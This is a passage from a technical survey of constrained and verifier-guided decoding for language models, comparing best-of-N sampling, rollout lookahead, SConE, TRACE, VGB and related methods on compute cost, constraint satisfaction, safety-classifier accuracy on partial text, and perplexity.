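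The correlation within a single prompt is more relevant for choosing between candidates. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) measured this on 100 prompts and found that partial and final scores were positively correlated. But *TreeBoN* (2024), which tracked a reward model's scores sentence by sentence, found that a text with a low partial score could still finish with a high one. In one response, the score rose by 3.70 with one sentence and fell by 2.66 with another.

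Some change in the scores is normal, because exact values also change as a text develops. On average, the squared changes in exact values along a text add up to the variance of the final scores. If a reward model's squared changes add up to much more than that, the model is adding noise. This comparison would be a useful check on any verifier before it is used for lookahead.

How well a partial score predicts the final score also depends on where the text is cut. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) found that the two correlated much more closely when the text was cut at semantic boundaries instead of after a fixed number of tokens. A complete thought is more like the texts reward models are trained on.

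#### False alarms and how to reduce them

Li and colleagues measured what happens when a classifier trained on complete responses checks a response after every token. The figures are macro F1 scores out of 100, which average the classifier's performance on harmful and harmless responses:

| Classifier | Complete response | Checked after every token | Trained for unfinished text |
|---|---|---|---|
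| ModernBERT | 96.44 | 93.21 | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

Most of the decline came from false alarms. When the largest classifier checked every token, it caught 98% of harmful responses, up from 92%, but the share of harmless responses it let through fell from 93% to 63%. Repeated checking probably contributed, since a classifier has hundreds of chances to make a mistake on a long response. Li and colleagues allowed for this by stopping a response only after a set number of alarms, between one and ten.

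Training on labels for individual words as well as whole responses removed almost all of the loss for the two smaller Qwen models, and the largest did better than its counterpart that read complete responses. The word labels are crude, because every noun, verb or other content word in a harmful sentence counts as harmful, but they were good enough for this task.

Training on truncated texts is an older idea. *Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders* (2020) tested it on networks that normally read a whole sentence at once. It also tested two other methods, waiting for a few more words before answering and adding a guessed continuation. All three improved performance on unfinished input. Adding a guessed continuation is similar to how SConE drafts an ending.

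### How much the opening reveals

Some experiments suggest that the first part of a response contains most of the information needed to judge it. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, trained reward models on pairs of responses after cutting both to the same percentage of their original length. They then tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The figures are overall scores out of 100:

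| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

Using half of each response matched or nearly matched the results from the full data, and exceeded them on RLHFlow. People wrote the responses in SHP, so the effect isn't limited to text from language models. Qi and colleagues also compared a model fine-tuned on preferences with its original version, and found that their next-token distributions differed most at the start of a response.

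Scores in individual categories changed more than the overall scores. On Skywork, cutting responses to half their length raised the reasoning score from 70 to 78 but lowered the chat score from 81 to 73. Qi and colleagues cut each response to a percentage of its own length, so the longer of two responses stayed longer. A reward model's scores could therefore still depend on length, even without the endings.

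These models were also trained on shortened responses but tested on the benchmark's ordinary ones. The table therefore shows that openings are useful for training, but not that a verifier can score them accurately. In a separate test on shortened responses, agreement with human preferences was already high for short openings and rose as more text was included. Qi and colleagues offer no theory of why the signal comes early, and they warn that training on openings may improve benchmark results without bringing models closer to what people value.

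Mishra and colleagues provide evidence closer to constraint checking. They trained five classifiers on complete responses to detect harmful ones, then tested them on the first 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of each response. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a classifier finds most harmful responses with few false alarms. With the first 30% of the response, the classifiers scored about 85–95% as high as they did with the full response. Llama Guard, the best of them, scored 0.05 with only the prompt, 0.78 with 30% of the response and 0.885 with all of it.

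Refusals are easier to detect early because a model often refuses or agrees in its first few words. Other constraints can fail at any point in the text. Suppose each token of a 60-token text has a 1% chance of being an insult, regardless of earlier tokens. The base rate for an insult-free text is 55%. After 30 clean tokens, $V$ has risen only to 74%, and it is the same for every clean prefix of that length, so even a perfect scorer couldn't tell which texts will fail. The evidence on early tokens therefore applies best to constraints that depend on an initial choice, such as a topic or a refusal.

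### A controlled test of prompt length

To isolate the effect of prefix length, a researcher could make five prompts from each of 300 film reviews by cutting the review after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 words. The researcher would need to keep the base model, verifier, sampling settings and total text length the same for every prompt, along with whether the verifier's input includes the prompt. The test could be repeated with the number of new tokens held constant instead of the total length.

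The first measurement is the base rate at each cut. With 64 ordinary samples per prompt, the sampling error in the average over 300 prompts would be less than half a percentage point. The same samples would give best-of-N's success rate for several values of N. Re and colleagues' estimators might reduce the number of samples needed, but the reduction could be small, since the variance fell by a median of 12% in their experiment on estimating event probabilities with learned approximations to $V$.

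SConE would then generate ten outputs from each prompt, and a second classifier would grade the outputs of both methods. The results should include the average and spread of the base rates, and separate figures for positive and negative reviews. Longer openings will probably make success rarer on negative reviews.

Repeating the test on reviews written by the base model would provide a check. Apart from sampling error, the average base rate must then be the same at all five cuts, and best-of-N's average gain can't increase with length when the same verifier selects and grades. Theory doesn't determine how SConE's gain would change. If SConE's gain stayed high at 16 and 32 words while best-of-N's fell, lookahead would be most useful for long prompts that have started badly. If both gains fell, SConE's estimates would be failing on the same prompts where best-of-N runs out of successful samples.

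## What each method costs, and comparison at equal budget

Best-of-N may not produce a successful sample at a given N, but a developer can always draw more. Whether lookahead is worthwhile therefore depends on how many samples best-of-N could draw within the same budget.

### What to count

Compute is usually measured by the number of tokens the base model generates, including tokens in discarded texts. Verifier calls add little compute if the verifier is a keyword check, but a lot if it is a large network. Waiting time depends on how many model runs must happen in sequence. Best-of-N can generate all its texts in parallel, so with enough hardware the user waits about as long as for a single text.

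Generating many texts at once takes more memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token of every unfinished text. According to *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, practical values of N range from 4 to 128, and values in the thousands can require dozens of processors or more.

Some methods also need training before their first use. Most lookahead methods need the base model's token probabilities too, and a company that sells access to a model may not provide them. For an output of $T$ tokens, the costs are:

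| Method | Base-model tokens | Verifier or scorer calls | Base-model runs in sequence | One-time training | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | $NT$ | $N$ | $T$ | None | Not needed |
| Full rollouts, $k$ candidates | $T + kT(T-1)/2$ | $kT$ | $T(T+1)/2$ | None | Needed |
| Prefix scorer, $k$ candidates | $T$ | $kT$ | $T$ | A scorer for each constraint | Needed |
| TRACE | $T$ | None | $T$ | An HMM for each base model, word weights for each constraint | Needed |

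### An equal budget of generated tokens

Suppose the output has 25 tokens, and at every step lookahead sampling tries ten candidate tokens and completes the text once from each. Completing the text takes 24 more tokens from a candidate for the first position, 23 from a candidate for the second, and so on, for a total of 300. With ten candidates per step, the completions take 3,000 tokens, and the output takes another 25. Best-of-N could generate 121 complete samples with the same 3,025 tokens.

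By the success formula for best-of-N, 121 samples fail only about three times in a million at a base rate of 0.1, which leaves lookahead almost no room to improve. Best-of-N succeeds 70% of the time at a base rate of 0.01 and only 11% at 0.001. Lookahead has to beat these figures to justify its computation, but one rollout per candidate gives a very noisy estimate when success is rare.

Best-of-N has a larger advantage on longer texts. With the budget lookahead sampling needs for one text of $T$ tokens and $k$ candidates per token, best-of-N can draw $1 + k(T-1)/2$ samples. For 100 tokens and ten candidates, that is 496 samples. Lookahead sampling must also finish the rollouts for one token before it starts those for the next. Even if the candidates at each token are rolled out in parallel, a 25-token text takes 325 model runs in sequence, 13 times as many as best-of-N.

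This count omits one advantage of full rollouts. Each is a finished text, so the program produces 250 finished texts with the compute needed for 121 and can return any that passes. But many of the 250 share an opening, so they tend to fail together.

#### Drafting the rollouts with a small model

A smaller model can generate the rollouts faster. Let $c$ be the small model's time per token divided by the large model's. Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) measured $c$ for several pairs of models in *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads*. For OPT models with 125 million and 13 billion parameters, $c$ was 0.077, although the small model has only about a hundredth of the parameters. For Qwen1.5 models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, it was about 0.35.

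In the 25-token example, the rollouts then cost as much as $3{,}000c$ tokens from the large model:

| Model that drafts the rollouts | Total cost in large-model tokens | Equivalent N | Best-of-N success, base rate 0.1 | Best-of-N success, base rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The large model | 3,025 | 121 | over 99.9% | 70% |
| Small model, $c = 0.35$ | 1,075 | 43 | 99% | 35% |
| Small model, $c = 0.077$ | 256 | 10 | 65% | 10% |

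Lookahead uses the least compute when a small model writes the drafts, and at that budget it only has to beat best-of-10. But its estimates then describe how the small model would finish the text, which may differ from how the large model would.

### Rollout lookahead in practice

Nakshatri and colleagues measured how much rollouts improve constraint satisfaction and how much computation they require. They tested 1,000 keyword sets from the CommonGen benchmark and 2,000 conversations in which the model had to reply harmlessly to people trying to get harmful answers.

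The rollout method takes the three most probable next tokens, extends each with its most probable continuation, and keeps the token whose continuation scores highest. Continuations were three tokens long in the keyword task and five in the harmlessness task. A program counted the keywords. For harmlessness, a reward model scored the continuations and a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard, graded the replies, so the same model didn't both steer and grade them.

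The table gives the results for OPT-13B. Speeds are relative to rollouts by the large model, and greedy decoding always takes the most probable token:

| Method | Keywords: speed | All keywords present | Harmless replies: speed | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 8.62 | 60.8% | 14.72 | 80.30% |
| Rollouts by OPT-13B | 1 | 93.1% | 1 | 91.75% |
| Rollouts by OPT-1.3B | 3.90 | 87.5% | 4.34 | 90.60% |
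| Rollouts by OPT-125M | 5.40 | 81.7% | 7.17 | 89.65% |
| Speculative lookahead, OPT-1.3B | 4.97 | 81.7% | 8.90 | 86.05% |
| Speculative lookahead, OPT-125M | 5.54 | 79.8% | 12.15 | 87.85% |

Rollouts by the large model raised full keyword coverage by 32 points and the share of harmless replies by 11. The speeds are calculated from the number of runs of each model per output token, weighted by $c$, not measured in clock time, and they exclude the time for the reward function. If a program extended the three candidates in parallel, the user would wait only about four times as long as with greedy decoding for keywords, and six times as long for harmless replies.

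#### Speculative lookahead

Speculative lookahead is based on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models. A large model has to generate tokens one by one, but it can check several existing tokens in a single run. So a small model drafts a few tokens, and the large model checks them and accepts those before the first one that differs from what it would have generated.

Nakshatri and colleagues add a check on the constraint. If the large model accepts enough of the draft and the reward function scores the accepted part highly enough, the program keeps all the accepted tokens, so one draft serves as both lookahead and output. If the large model rejects too much, it may generate one or two tokens, and the small model then drafts a continuation to test whether the reward has improved. If neither approach works, or if the large model accepts a draft that scores badly, the small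 model generates rollouts for the three most probable tokens.

The thresholds for "enough" need tuning for each task and pair of models. The two models must also share a vocabulary, so in practice they have to come from the same family.

The abstract reports speed-ups of 2.2 to 12.15 times over ordinary rollouts "without significant performance reduction". In the full results, the speed-ups for speculative lookahead range from 2.96 to 12.15 times, and the 2.2 figure seems to come from plain rollouts by a small model. Constraint satisfaction fell by widely varying amounts. Full keyword coverage dropped by 11 to 13 points with OPT, about 4 with Bloomz and 3 with Qwen, while the share of harmless replies dropped by 1.5 to 6 points.

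#### What best-of-N could have done

Nakshatri and colleagues didn't test best-of-N, but their figures allow a rough comparison. On the keyword task, ordinary rollouts took 8.62 runs of OPT-13B per output token, slightly more than best-of-8 would take. A single sample with top-p at 0.5 contained all the keywords 54.3% of the time. If every prompt had that same success rate, best-of-8 would succeed on 99.8% of prompts, well above the 93.1% for rollouts. The true figure would be lower because success rates differ between prompts, but we can't calculate how much lower from the published averages.

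The case for speculative lookahead with the smallest model is stronger, because it needed only about 1.6 large-model runs per token on this task. Differences between prompts can only reduce the average success of best-of-N, so best-of-2 with the same samples could reach at most 79.1%, while speculative lookahead reached 79.8% with less computation. Lookahead therefore looks most attractive on a very small budget, but best-of-N might well have done better with eight or more samples.

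### What SConE's comparison leaves open

Ahmed and colleagues do not report SConE's running time, number of model calls or memory use in their main text, so their settings give only a range for the equivalent N.

Each of SConE's two sampling chains starts from 25 tokens that the base model generates. If all ten candidates and both chains share one start, the base model generates 25 extra tokens for every output token, which is as many in total as best-of-26. If each chain for each candidate needs its own start, it generates 500 extra tokens, which is as many in total as best-of-501. These figures exclude the ModernBERT runs. The verifier also has to score a draft for each candidate and compute a gradient. For a 25-token text, this takes 250 evaluations with one draft per candidate and 2,000 with eight, while best-of-10 needs only ten evaluations and no gradients.

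This range is wide enough to change which method wins. On the non-toxic prompts, SConE led by 88% to 37% when steering towards toxicity. Best-of-46 would match it if all the prompts were equally hard, but they aren't, so best-of-N would need more than 46 samples, possibly many more. At equal budget, SConE wins this test if it uses as much compute as best-of-26, but best-of-N could be ahead if SConE uses as much as best-of-501.

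To settle the question, someone would have to time both methods on the same hardware and raise N until the times matched. They should also compare memory, because SConE doesn't need to hold hundreds of full-length texts in memory at the same time unless it drafts for all the candidates at once.

### Choosing block by block

Blockwise best-of-K, which Mudgal and colleagues propose, lies between the two approaches. The program samples $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens, keeps the one that a prefix scorer rates highest, and repeats the process from there. For the same $K$, it generates as many tokens as best-of-K, but the user can start reading after the first block. The base model must be able to continue a given prefix but doesn't need to expose token probabilities.

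Selecting block by block can save samples. Suppose a text has four blocks, each acceptable with probability 0.3, and all four must be acceptable. A single sample succeeds with probability $0.3^4$, or 0.8%, and best-of-4 succeeds 3.2% of the time. Blockwise best-of-4 with a perfect scorer finds an acceptable block at each stage with probability $1 - 0.7^4 = 0.76$, so it succeeds overall 33% of the time. Best-of-N would need 50 samples to match that.

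If the scorer's ratings are meaningless, however, the four choices are random and the result is an ordinary sample. Blockwise selection then succeeds 0.8% of the time, which is worse than best-of-4 with a reliable verifier at the end.

Mudgal and colleagues bound the method's KL divergence from the base model by adding up the best-of-K bound for each block. For an output of $L$ tokens, this gives

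$$D \le \left\lceil \frac{L}{M} \right\rceil \left(\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}\right)$$

With $K = 4$ and four blocks, the upper bound on distance from the base model is 2.55, compared with 2.71 for a single choice among 40 complete texts. Blockwise selection may therefore move about as far from the base model with a tenth of the tokens. The actual distances may be smaller than these bounds, and moving further helps only if the scorer is right.

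#### How much smaller K can be

Mudgal and colleagues report that blockwise selection reached the same reward as best-of-K with a $K$ up to ten times smaller. The evidence comes from a task in which the reward was response length, where blockwise selection with $K = 6$ produced about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. Length is easy to predict from unfinished text, and when length is the true goal, the verifier's score cannot differ from that goal.

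The advantage didn't carry over to the harder tasks. On helpful and harmless dialogue, blockwise selection won far more comparisons against the base model than token-by-token steering did, but it didn't match best-of-K at the same KL divergence. It also fell short of best-of-K on summaries. It did match best-of-K on dialogue when used with a different base model, without retraining the scorer.

In one test, Mudgal and colleagues compared blockwise best-of-4 with ordinary best-of-4 on dialogue, keeping the number of texts in progress fixed at four. They started from a model already fine-tuned on human preferences, and the two methods performed about equally. Larger blocks gave better results for a given KL divergence, but Mudgal and colleagues didn't go beyond 32 tokens because the savings over best-of-K would disappear.

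### Rejecting weak samples early

A program can also save tokens within best-of-N by abandoning samples that start badly. Suppose it begins 100 texts of 100 tokens each, scores them after 25 tokens and finishes only the best 20. It generates $2{,}500 + 1{,}500 = 4{,}000$ tokens instead of 10,000, the same number as best-of-40. The result is as good as best-of-100 if the text that would have scored highest is always among the 20 finished, but only as good as best-of-20 if the early scores are unrelated to the final ones.

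*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* starts with as many as several thousand texts, because short texts take little memory and ordinary best-of-N leaves much of a processor's capacity idle at first. Whenever memory is nearly full, the method scores the unfinished texts with a reward model, drops a fixed share with the lowest scores and continues generating the rest. In tests on general instructions, best-of-N needed 16 to 32 processors to match the reward this method reached on one, with a similar waiting time.

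*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* also gives an example with 1,000 responses to one prompt, in which stopping the weaker ones after 256 tokens would have saved 85.5% of the tokens without losing the best response. That calculation uses the best response's score at that point as the cut-off, which can't be known in advance.

Rejecting candidates too early can waste computation. In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025), the correlation between partial and final scores was about 0.78 after 32 tokens and over 0.90 after 64. Rejecting at 64 tokens instead of 32 gave higher accuracy and took less computation overall, because the program finished fewer weak candidates.

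Early rejection can't succeed more often than best-of-N with the same number of starting texts. It reduces the computation needed for a large N but, unlike choosing among blocks, doesn't change the base model's chance of producing a rare success.

### Running times and training

Weng and colleagues report that TRACE takes about 1.1 times as long as ordinary generation, because the HMM calculation is small next to a run of the language model. They compare it with other steering methods:

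| Method | Running time relative to ordinary generation |
|---|---|
| TRACE | 1.1 |
| GeDi and DExperts, which run extra language models at each step | 2–3 |
| A longer prompt with instructions and examples | about 3 |
| Mix and Match | 7.5 |
| MuCoLa | 15–20 |
| PPLM | 40 |

The figure for TRACE applies to one text at a time. The ratio may be different on a server that handles many texts together, because a single text usually leaves part of the processor idle, and the HMM can use that spare capacity.

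TRACE uses 1.1 times the compute of ordinary generation, so with the same budget best-of-N could draw barely more than one sample. That ratio excludes training. Fitting the word weights for a new constraint takes about ten seconds or less, compared with five hours for GeDi and up to 16 for DExperts, although the older figures come from different hardware. Training the HMM takes more compute because it requires ten million texts, as many as best-of-10 generates to produce a million outputs. Training one makes sense for a service that generates millions of texts or enforces many different constraints, and much less for someone who needs a few thousand outputs.

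### When checking partial text removes an exponential cost

In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) study how many calls to the base model it takes to satisfy a constraint, where each call draws one token. They compare sampling whole texts with sampling token by token under a process verifier. Their ideal process verifier accepts a prefix exactly when at least one continuation would satisfy the constraint.

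Their simplest example is a model that writes random bits, with the constraint that all $T$ bits must be 0. A whole text passes with probability $2^{-T}$, so rejection sampling needs $2^T T$ calls on average. With the process verifier, the program redraws each bit until it gets a 0, which takes an average of two calls per bit, or $2T$ in all. For 25 bits, that is 50 calls instead of 839 million. The difference arises because rejection sampling has to get every bit right in the same attempt, so the probabilities multiply, whereas the calls needed to redraw each bit separately only add up.

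The saving depends on detecting failures as they happen. In the two-token example, the process verifier accepts both *a* and *b*, as masking does. After *a*, the program needs 100 draws on average to get "good". Rejection sampling can abandon *a* and start again, so it needs only 34 calls overall, while the program makes about 91. The program's outputs also have the same distortion as with masking.

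These counts include a model run for every draw. A program that can see the token probabilities can redraw from the same list, as the one by Lipkin and colleagues does. It then needs only one model run per position, and the extra computation for each redraw is in the verifier.

#### Two hardness results

Botta and colleagues also prove that some constraints are hard for any method that lacks a process verifier. In one proof, the model writes $T-1$ random bits and then a last bit that makes the number of 1s odd, except after one secret sequence, when it makes the number even. The constraint is that the number must be even, so a method can succeed only by finding the secret sequence. They give a lower bound of $2^{T-1}$ on the expected number of calls. Guessing in random order would take about half that many, which is still exponential in $T$.

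But their own process verifier wouldn't help here. Any unfinished sequence of bits can still end with an even number of 1s, so the verifier accepts them all. The program needs information about which endings the model can actually write, and the future satisfaction probability provides it.

The second proof uses a model that generates every sequence of bits with equal probability. Each bit determines whether a given number is included in a sum, and the sum must equal a set total. Checking a finished sequence is easy, but finding one that passes is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. A perfect process verifier would make the search easy, so computing its answers must be just as hard. The verifier can remove the work of searching only if that work was already done in training, or if a special structure, such as a grammar, makes it easier.

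### When the check makes mistakes

Real process verifiers are imperfect, so Botta and colleagues let the program erase its last few tokens when a trained verifier rejects a prefix. The program fills the erased positions with the most probable tokens and then resumes sampling. It may do this only a few times per text, to limit the harm when the verifier wrongly rejects a prefix.

The first test used a small model trained to write balanced brackets, with 10,000 unusual openings. With up to four corrections of four tokens each, the average number of errors fell from 462 to 200. When top-p sampling had already removed unlikely tokens, the average fell from 240 to 179.

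In the next experiment, CodeLlama wrote test cases for a Python function, and the score was the share that were both correct and distinct. Backtracking reached 71.4%, compared with 66.0% for the best ordinary sampling settings, a difference little larger than the standard error. Choosing the best of two blocks at each stage gave 68.4%, and the best of eight only 55.9%. Backtracking also produced more distinct correct cases per model call than the alternatives. Allowing ten corrections instead of four lowered its score to 69.2%, and a perfect verifier raised it only to 71.9%, so the base model was probably the main remaining limitation.

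#### How small errors accumulate

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that even slight errors in estimating the probability that a text will end up satisfying the constraint can badly distort a long text. In its example, a model writes *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability but must not write *c*, so the correct output is a random sequence of *a* and *b*. Suppose the estimate is 10% too high whenever a prefix ends in *a*, and otherwise exact.

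Each estimate is off by at most 10%, but the error compounds at every token. After 25 tokens, a text of only *a* is $1.1^{25}$, or about 11, times as likely as a text of only *b*, although the two should be equally likely. Every output still satisfies the constraint, but the sampler's distribution moves away from the conditional distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that in this example the distance between the two grows at least in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until it levels off.

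Their remedy, VGB, turns generation into a random walk that can go backwards. From an unfinished text $y$, the program adds a token $z$ with weight $p(z \mid y)\,\hat V(y,z)$, where $\hat V$ is the estimated future satisfaction probability, or removes the last token with weight $\hat V(y)$. Half the time, it leaves the text unchanged, which the proof requires.

In the long run, the walk moves from a text to its parent (the same text without its last token) as often as it moves back. The frequency is proportional to $p(y)\hat V(y)$, where $y$ is the longer text. A finished text's only neighbour is its parent, so the walk visits it in proportion to $p(y)\hat V(y)$ alone. If the program uses the true verifier for finished texts, these visits follow the conditional distribution exactly, so errors in the estimates for unfinished texts cancel.

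Bad estimates still slow the walk down. The guarantee requires every estimate to be within a fixed factor of the true value, so a small absolute error isn't enough. If the true value is 0.001, an estimate of 0.002 is off by only 0.001 but doubles the token's weight, which makes rare constraints difficult for this method too.

VGB stayed closer to the target distribution than one-way sampling on the *a*, *b* and *c* task with a trained scorer, and the gap grew with length. On bracket sequences, no setting of blockwise best-of-N beat VGB on both accuracy and variety when the two methods made a similar number of calls to the base model. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of the improvements required extra computation.

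The computation required also grows quickly with length. Even an improved version of VGB's walk takes on the order of $T^2$ steps to produce a text of $T$ tokens, ignoring constants and logarithms. Generating $T$ complete samples also takes $T^2$ tokens, so the equal-budget comparison is with best-of-$T$. For a 100-token text, best-of-100 succeeds 95% of the time if the base model satisfies the constraint 3% of the time, and with a reliable pass/fail verifier its successes follow the conditional distribution exactly. Backtracking of this kind is therefore worth the computation only for constraints that the base model satisfies much less than 3% of the time.

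## Whether better constraint satisfaction raises or lowers perplexity

Better constraint satisfaction can raise or lower perplexity, depending on whether texts that meet the constraint are more predictable than texts that break it, and on how often the method fails. Papers on constrained generation usually report perplexity to show how well the steered text reads, and they treat a small rise as a small loss of fluency, though the rise may instead come from better constraint satisfaction.

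### Entropy and distance from the base model

The entropy of a distribution $q$ measures how varied its texts are:

$$H(q) = -\sum_x q(x)\log q(x)$$

It is zero when a method always writes the same text. If the base model $p$ scores the texts that a method $q$ writes, their average negative log probability splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x q(x)\log p(x) = H(q) + D(q\,\|\,p)$$

Let $p$ be the base model's distribution over texts and $q$ the method's. Writing $\log p$ as $\log q - \log(q/p)$ and averaging over texts drawn from $q$ shows that $-\mathbb{E}_q[\log p]$ equals the entropy of $q$ plus the KL divergence from $q$ to $p$, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$. If all texts have $T$ tokens, dividing this sum by $T$ and taking the exponential gives the perplexity. A low perplexity can therefore mean that the method stays close to the base model, or that it keeps writing the same few texts.

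In the three-colour language from the first section, perplexity can give a worse sampler a better score. "Red" has probability 0.8 and the other two words have 0.1 each, so ordinary five-word texts have an entropy of 3.20 and a perplexity of 1.89. A broken sampler that only writes "red red red red red" has a KL divergence of 1.12 from the model, but because its entropy is zero, its perplexity is only 1.25.

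### When conditioning lowers perplexity

Exact conditioning always has a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$ from the base model, where $p$ is the base rate. That seems to imply a higher perplexity, but entropy changes too. Let $L_{\text{pass}}$ and $L_{\text{fail}}$ be the average negative log probabilities of passing and failing texts. Ordinary sampling averages

$$p\,L_{\text{pass}} + (1-p)\,L_{\text{fail}}$$

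while exact conditioning averages $L_{\text{pass}}$. Conditioning lowers perplexity whenever passing texts are more probable on average than failing ones, because entropy then falls by more than $\log(1/p)$.

Suppose the constraint in the colour language is that "blue" must not appear. The base rate is 59%, and exact conditioning lowers perplexity from 1.89 to 1.57. If "blue" must appear at least once, the base rate is 41% and perplexity rises to 2.47. The unsteered perplexity always lies between the two constrained values, so on a single prompt, requiring an attribute and forbidding it can't both raise perplexity under exact conditioning. Both can raise it across a set of prompts if the attribute is predictable after some prompts and surprising after others.

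Text length matters as well, because perplexity spreads the cost of conditioning over all the tokens. If entropy stays the same, perplexity rises by these amounts:

| Base rate | 25 tokens | 60 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 20% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 0.001 | 32% | 12% | 0.7% |

#### How failures improve the score

In the two-token example, where the text must end in "good", the methods compare as follows:

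| Method | Satisfaction rate | Entropy | KL divergence | Perplexity, all outputs | Perplexity, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 5.9% | 0.44 | 0 | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Best-of-10 | 46% | 1.00 | 0.63 | 2.26 | 5.10 |
| Exact conditioning | 100% | 0.43 | 2.83 | 5.10 | 5.10 |
| Masking | 100% | 0.33 | 4.21 | 9.67 | 9.67 |

Best-of-10 looks more than twice as fluent as exact conditioning when all outputs are counted, because it fails 54% of the time and most of its failures are the highly predictable "*a* and another word". The difference disappears among successful outputs, since best-of-N with a reliable pass/fail verifier draws its successes from the conditional distribution. Masking's perplexity stays high among successful outputs because masking favors "*a* good", the less probable of the two valid texts.

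### Why SConE's perplexity goes both ways

SConE's perplexity was slightly lower than best-of-10's when steering away from toxicity (14.88 against 15.46) and on the topic task (7.39 against 8.42). It was much higher on the sentiment task (20.96 against 10.84) and when steering towards toxicity (23.87 against 13.97). Ahmed and colleagues explain only the result for steering towards toxicity, and they didn't test their explanation. The other explanations below are inferences from the published figures.

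#### Towards toxicity

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that perplexity rises because the base model is unlikely to write toxic text after harmless prompts. Best-of-N's failures are consistent with this explanation. By the earlier estimate, as few as 4.5% of its outputs on those prompts may have been toxic, so its perplexity there would mostly reflect nontoxic text.

Rarity alone probably doesn't explain SConE's perplexity of 23.87, though. Unsteered text had a perplexity of 12.18, and over 25 tokens the difference adds about 17 to a text's negative log probability. If entropy stayed the same and the base model did the scoring, exact conditioning would add that much only if the base rate were about one in 20 million. The base model wrote toxic text after harmless prompts in about one in a hundred samples on average.

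The rest of the rise must have another source. Toxic continuations may be more varied than ordinary ones, or the 70-billion-parameter scoring model may find them more surprising than the small base model does. SConE's rough estimates may also have pushed the text away from the conditional distribution. Best-of-N's toxic outputs could help show whether they did, because selection from ten samples can't move far from the base model. If those outputs have a perplexity near 24 on the same prompts, SConE's text is about as fluent as toxic text from this model gets. If their perplexity is nearer 15, SConE has reduced fluency more than toxicity requires.

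#### Away from toxicity and on topic

Both methods raised perplexity above the unsteered level in these two tests. The reported rises for best-of-10 were 27% for detoxification and 37% for topic, and distance from the base model can explain little of them. Best-of-10's KL divergence from the distribution it samples from is at most 1.40, which would raise perplexity by 6% over 25 tokens and by 2% over 60.

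Perhaps the small model's ordinary samples include repetitive texts, which are easy to predict, and the verifiers rank those texts lower. Selection would then make the output more varied, and the higher perplexity would be a good sign. The different sampling settings complicate this explanation, and the paper reports no diversity measure that could confirm it.

SConE's perplexity may be slightly lower than best-of-N's because the two methods use the score differently. When nearly every candidate is acceptable, SConE weights them almost equally, so its choice depends mostly on the base probabilities, whereas best-of-N still picks the highest-scoring candidate. Restricting SConE to the ten most probable tokens could also lower its perplexity.

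Ahmed and colleagues take the lower perplexity in the topic test as evidence of higher quality. By that standard, unsteered text was better still, at 6.16, and beam search was best, at 3.78. Yet in the detoxification test they attribute beam search's low perplexity to repetition. Low perplexity can't be evidence of quality in one case and of a defect in another unless something else distinguishes the two.

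#### Sentiment

We can infer little about SConE from the large gap on sentiment, because there are reasons, covered in an earlier section, to doubt the best-of-N row. Its sentiment scores hardly differ from those of unsteered text. Its perplexity is half the unsteered 21.18, which might happen if the row showed the effect of truncated sampling without selection.

SConE's perplexity of 20.96 is almost the same as the unsteered model's, although its average sentiment score was 36 points higher. This is expected in theory when the attribute is common. If half of all reviews are positive, exact conditioning adds only 0.69 to the negative log probability of a whole text, which raises the perplexity of a 25-token text by 3%.

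### Toxicity and fluency in TRACE and LTLA

The tests of TRACE and LTLA, the two methods that look ahead with a hidden Markov model, show the trade-off more clearly. Weng and colleagues used 10,000 prompts with 25 continuations each and measured perplexity with GPT2-XL. Average maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over prompts. Diversity is the number of distinct word pairs relative to length.

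They also ran a sharper version of TRACE that stretches the estimated satisfaction probabilities on a log-odds scale, so differences between tokens count for more. The table also includes the LTLA result of Yidou-Weng and colleagues and three other methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, Quark uses a form of reinforcement learning, and GeDi steers with a second language model.

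| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic text | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.57 | 0.87 |
| TRACE | 0.187 | 2.6% | 27.51 | 0.87 |
| TRACE, sharper | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.83 | 0.85 |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 1.5% | 29.81 | 0.85 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.59 | 0.76 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 | 0.80 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.03 | 0.84 |

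Within TRACE, reducing toxicity makes the text less fluent. The first version halves toxicity and raises perplexity by 8%. The sharper version reduces toxicity slightly more, with a total perplexity increase of 17%. Weng and colleagues varied the sharpening strength in steps and found the same pattern throughout.

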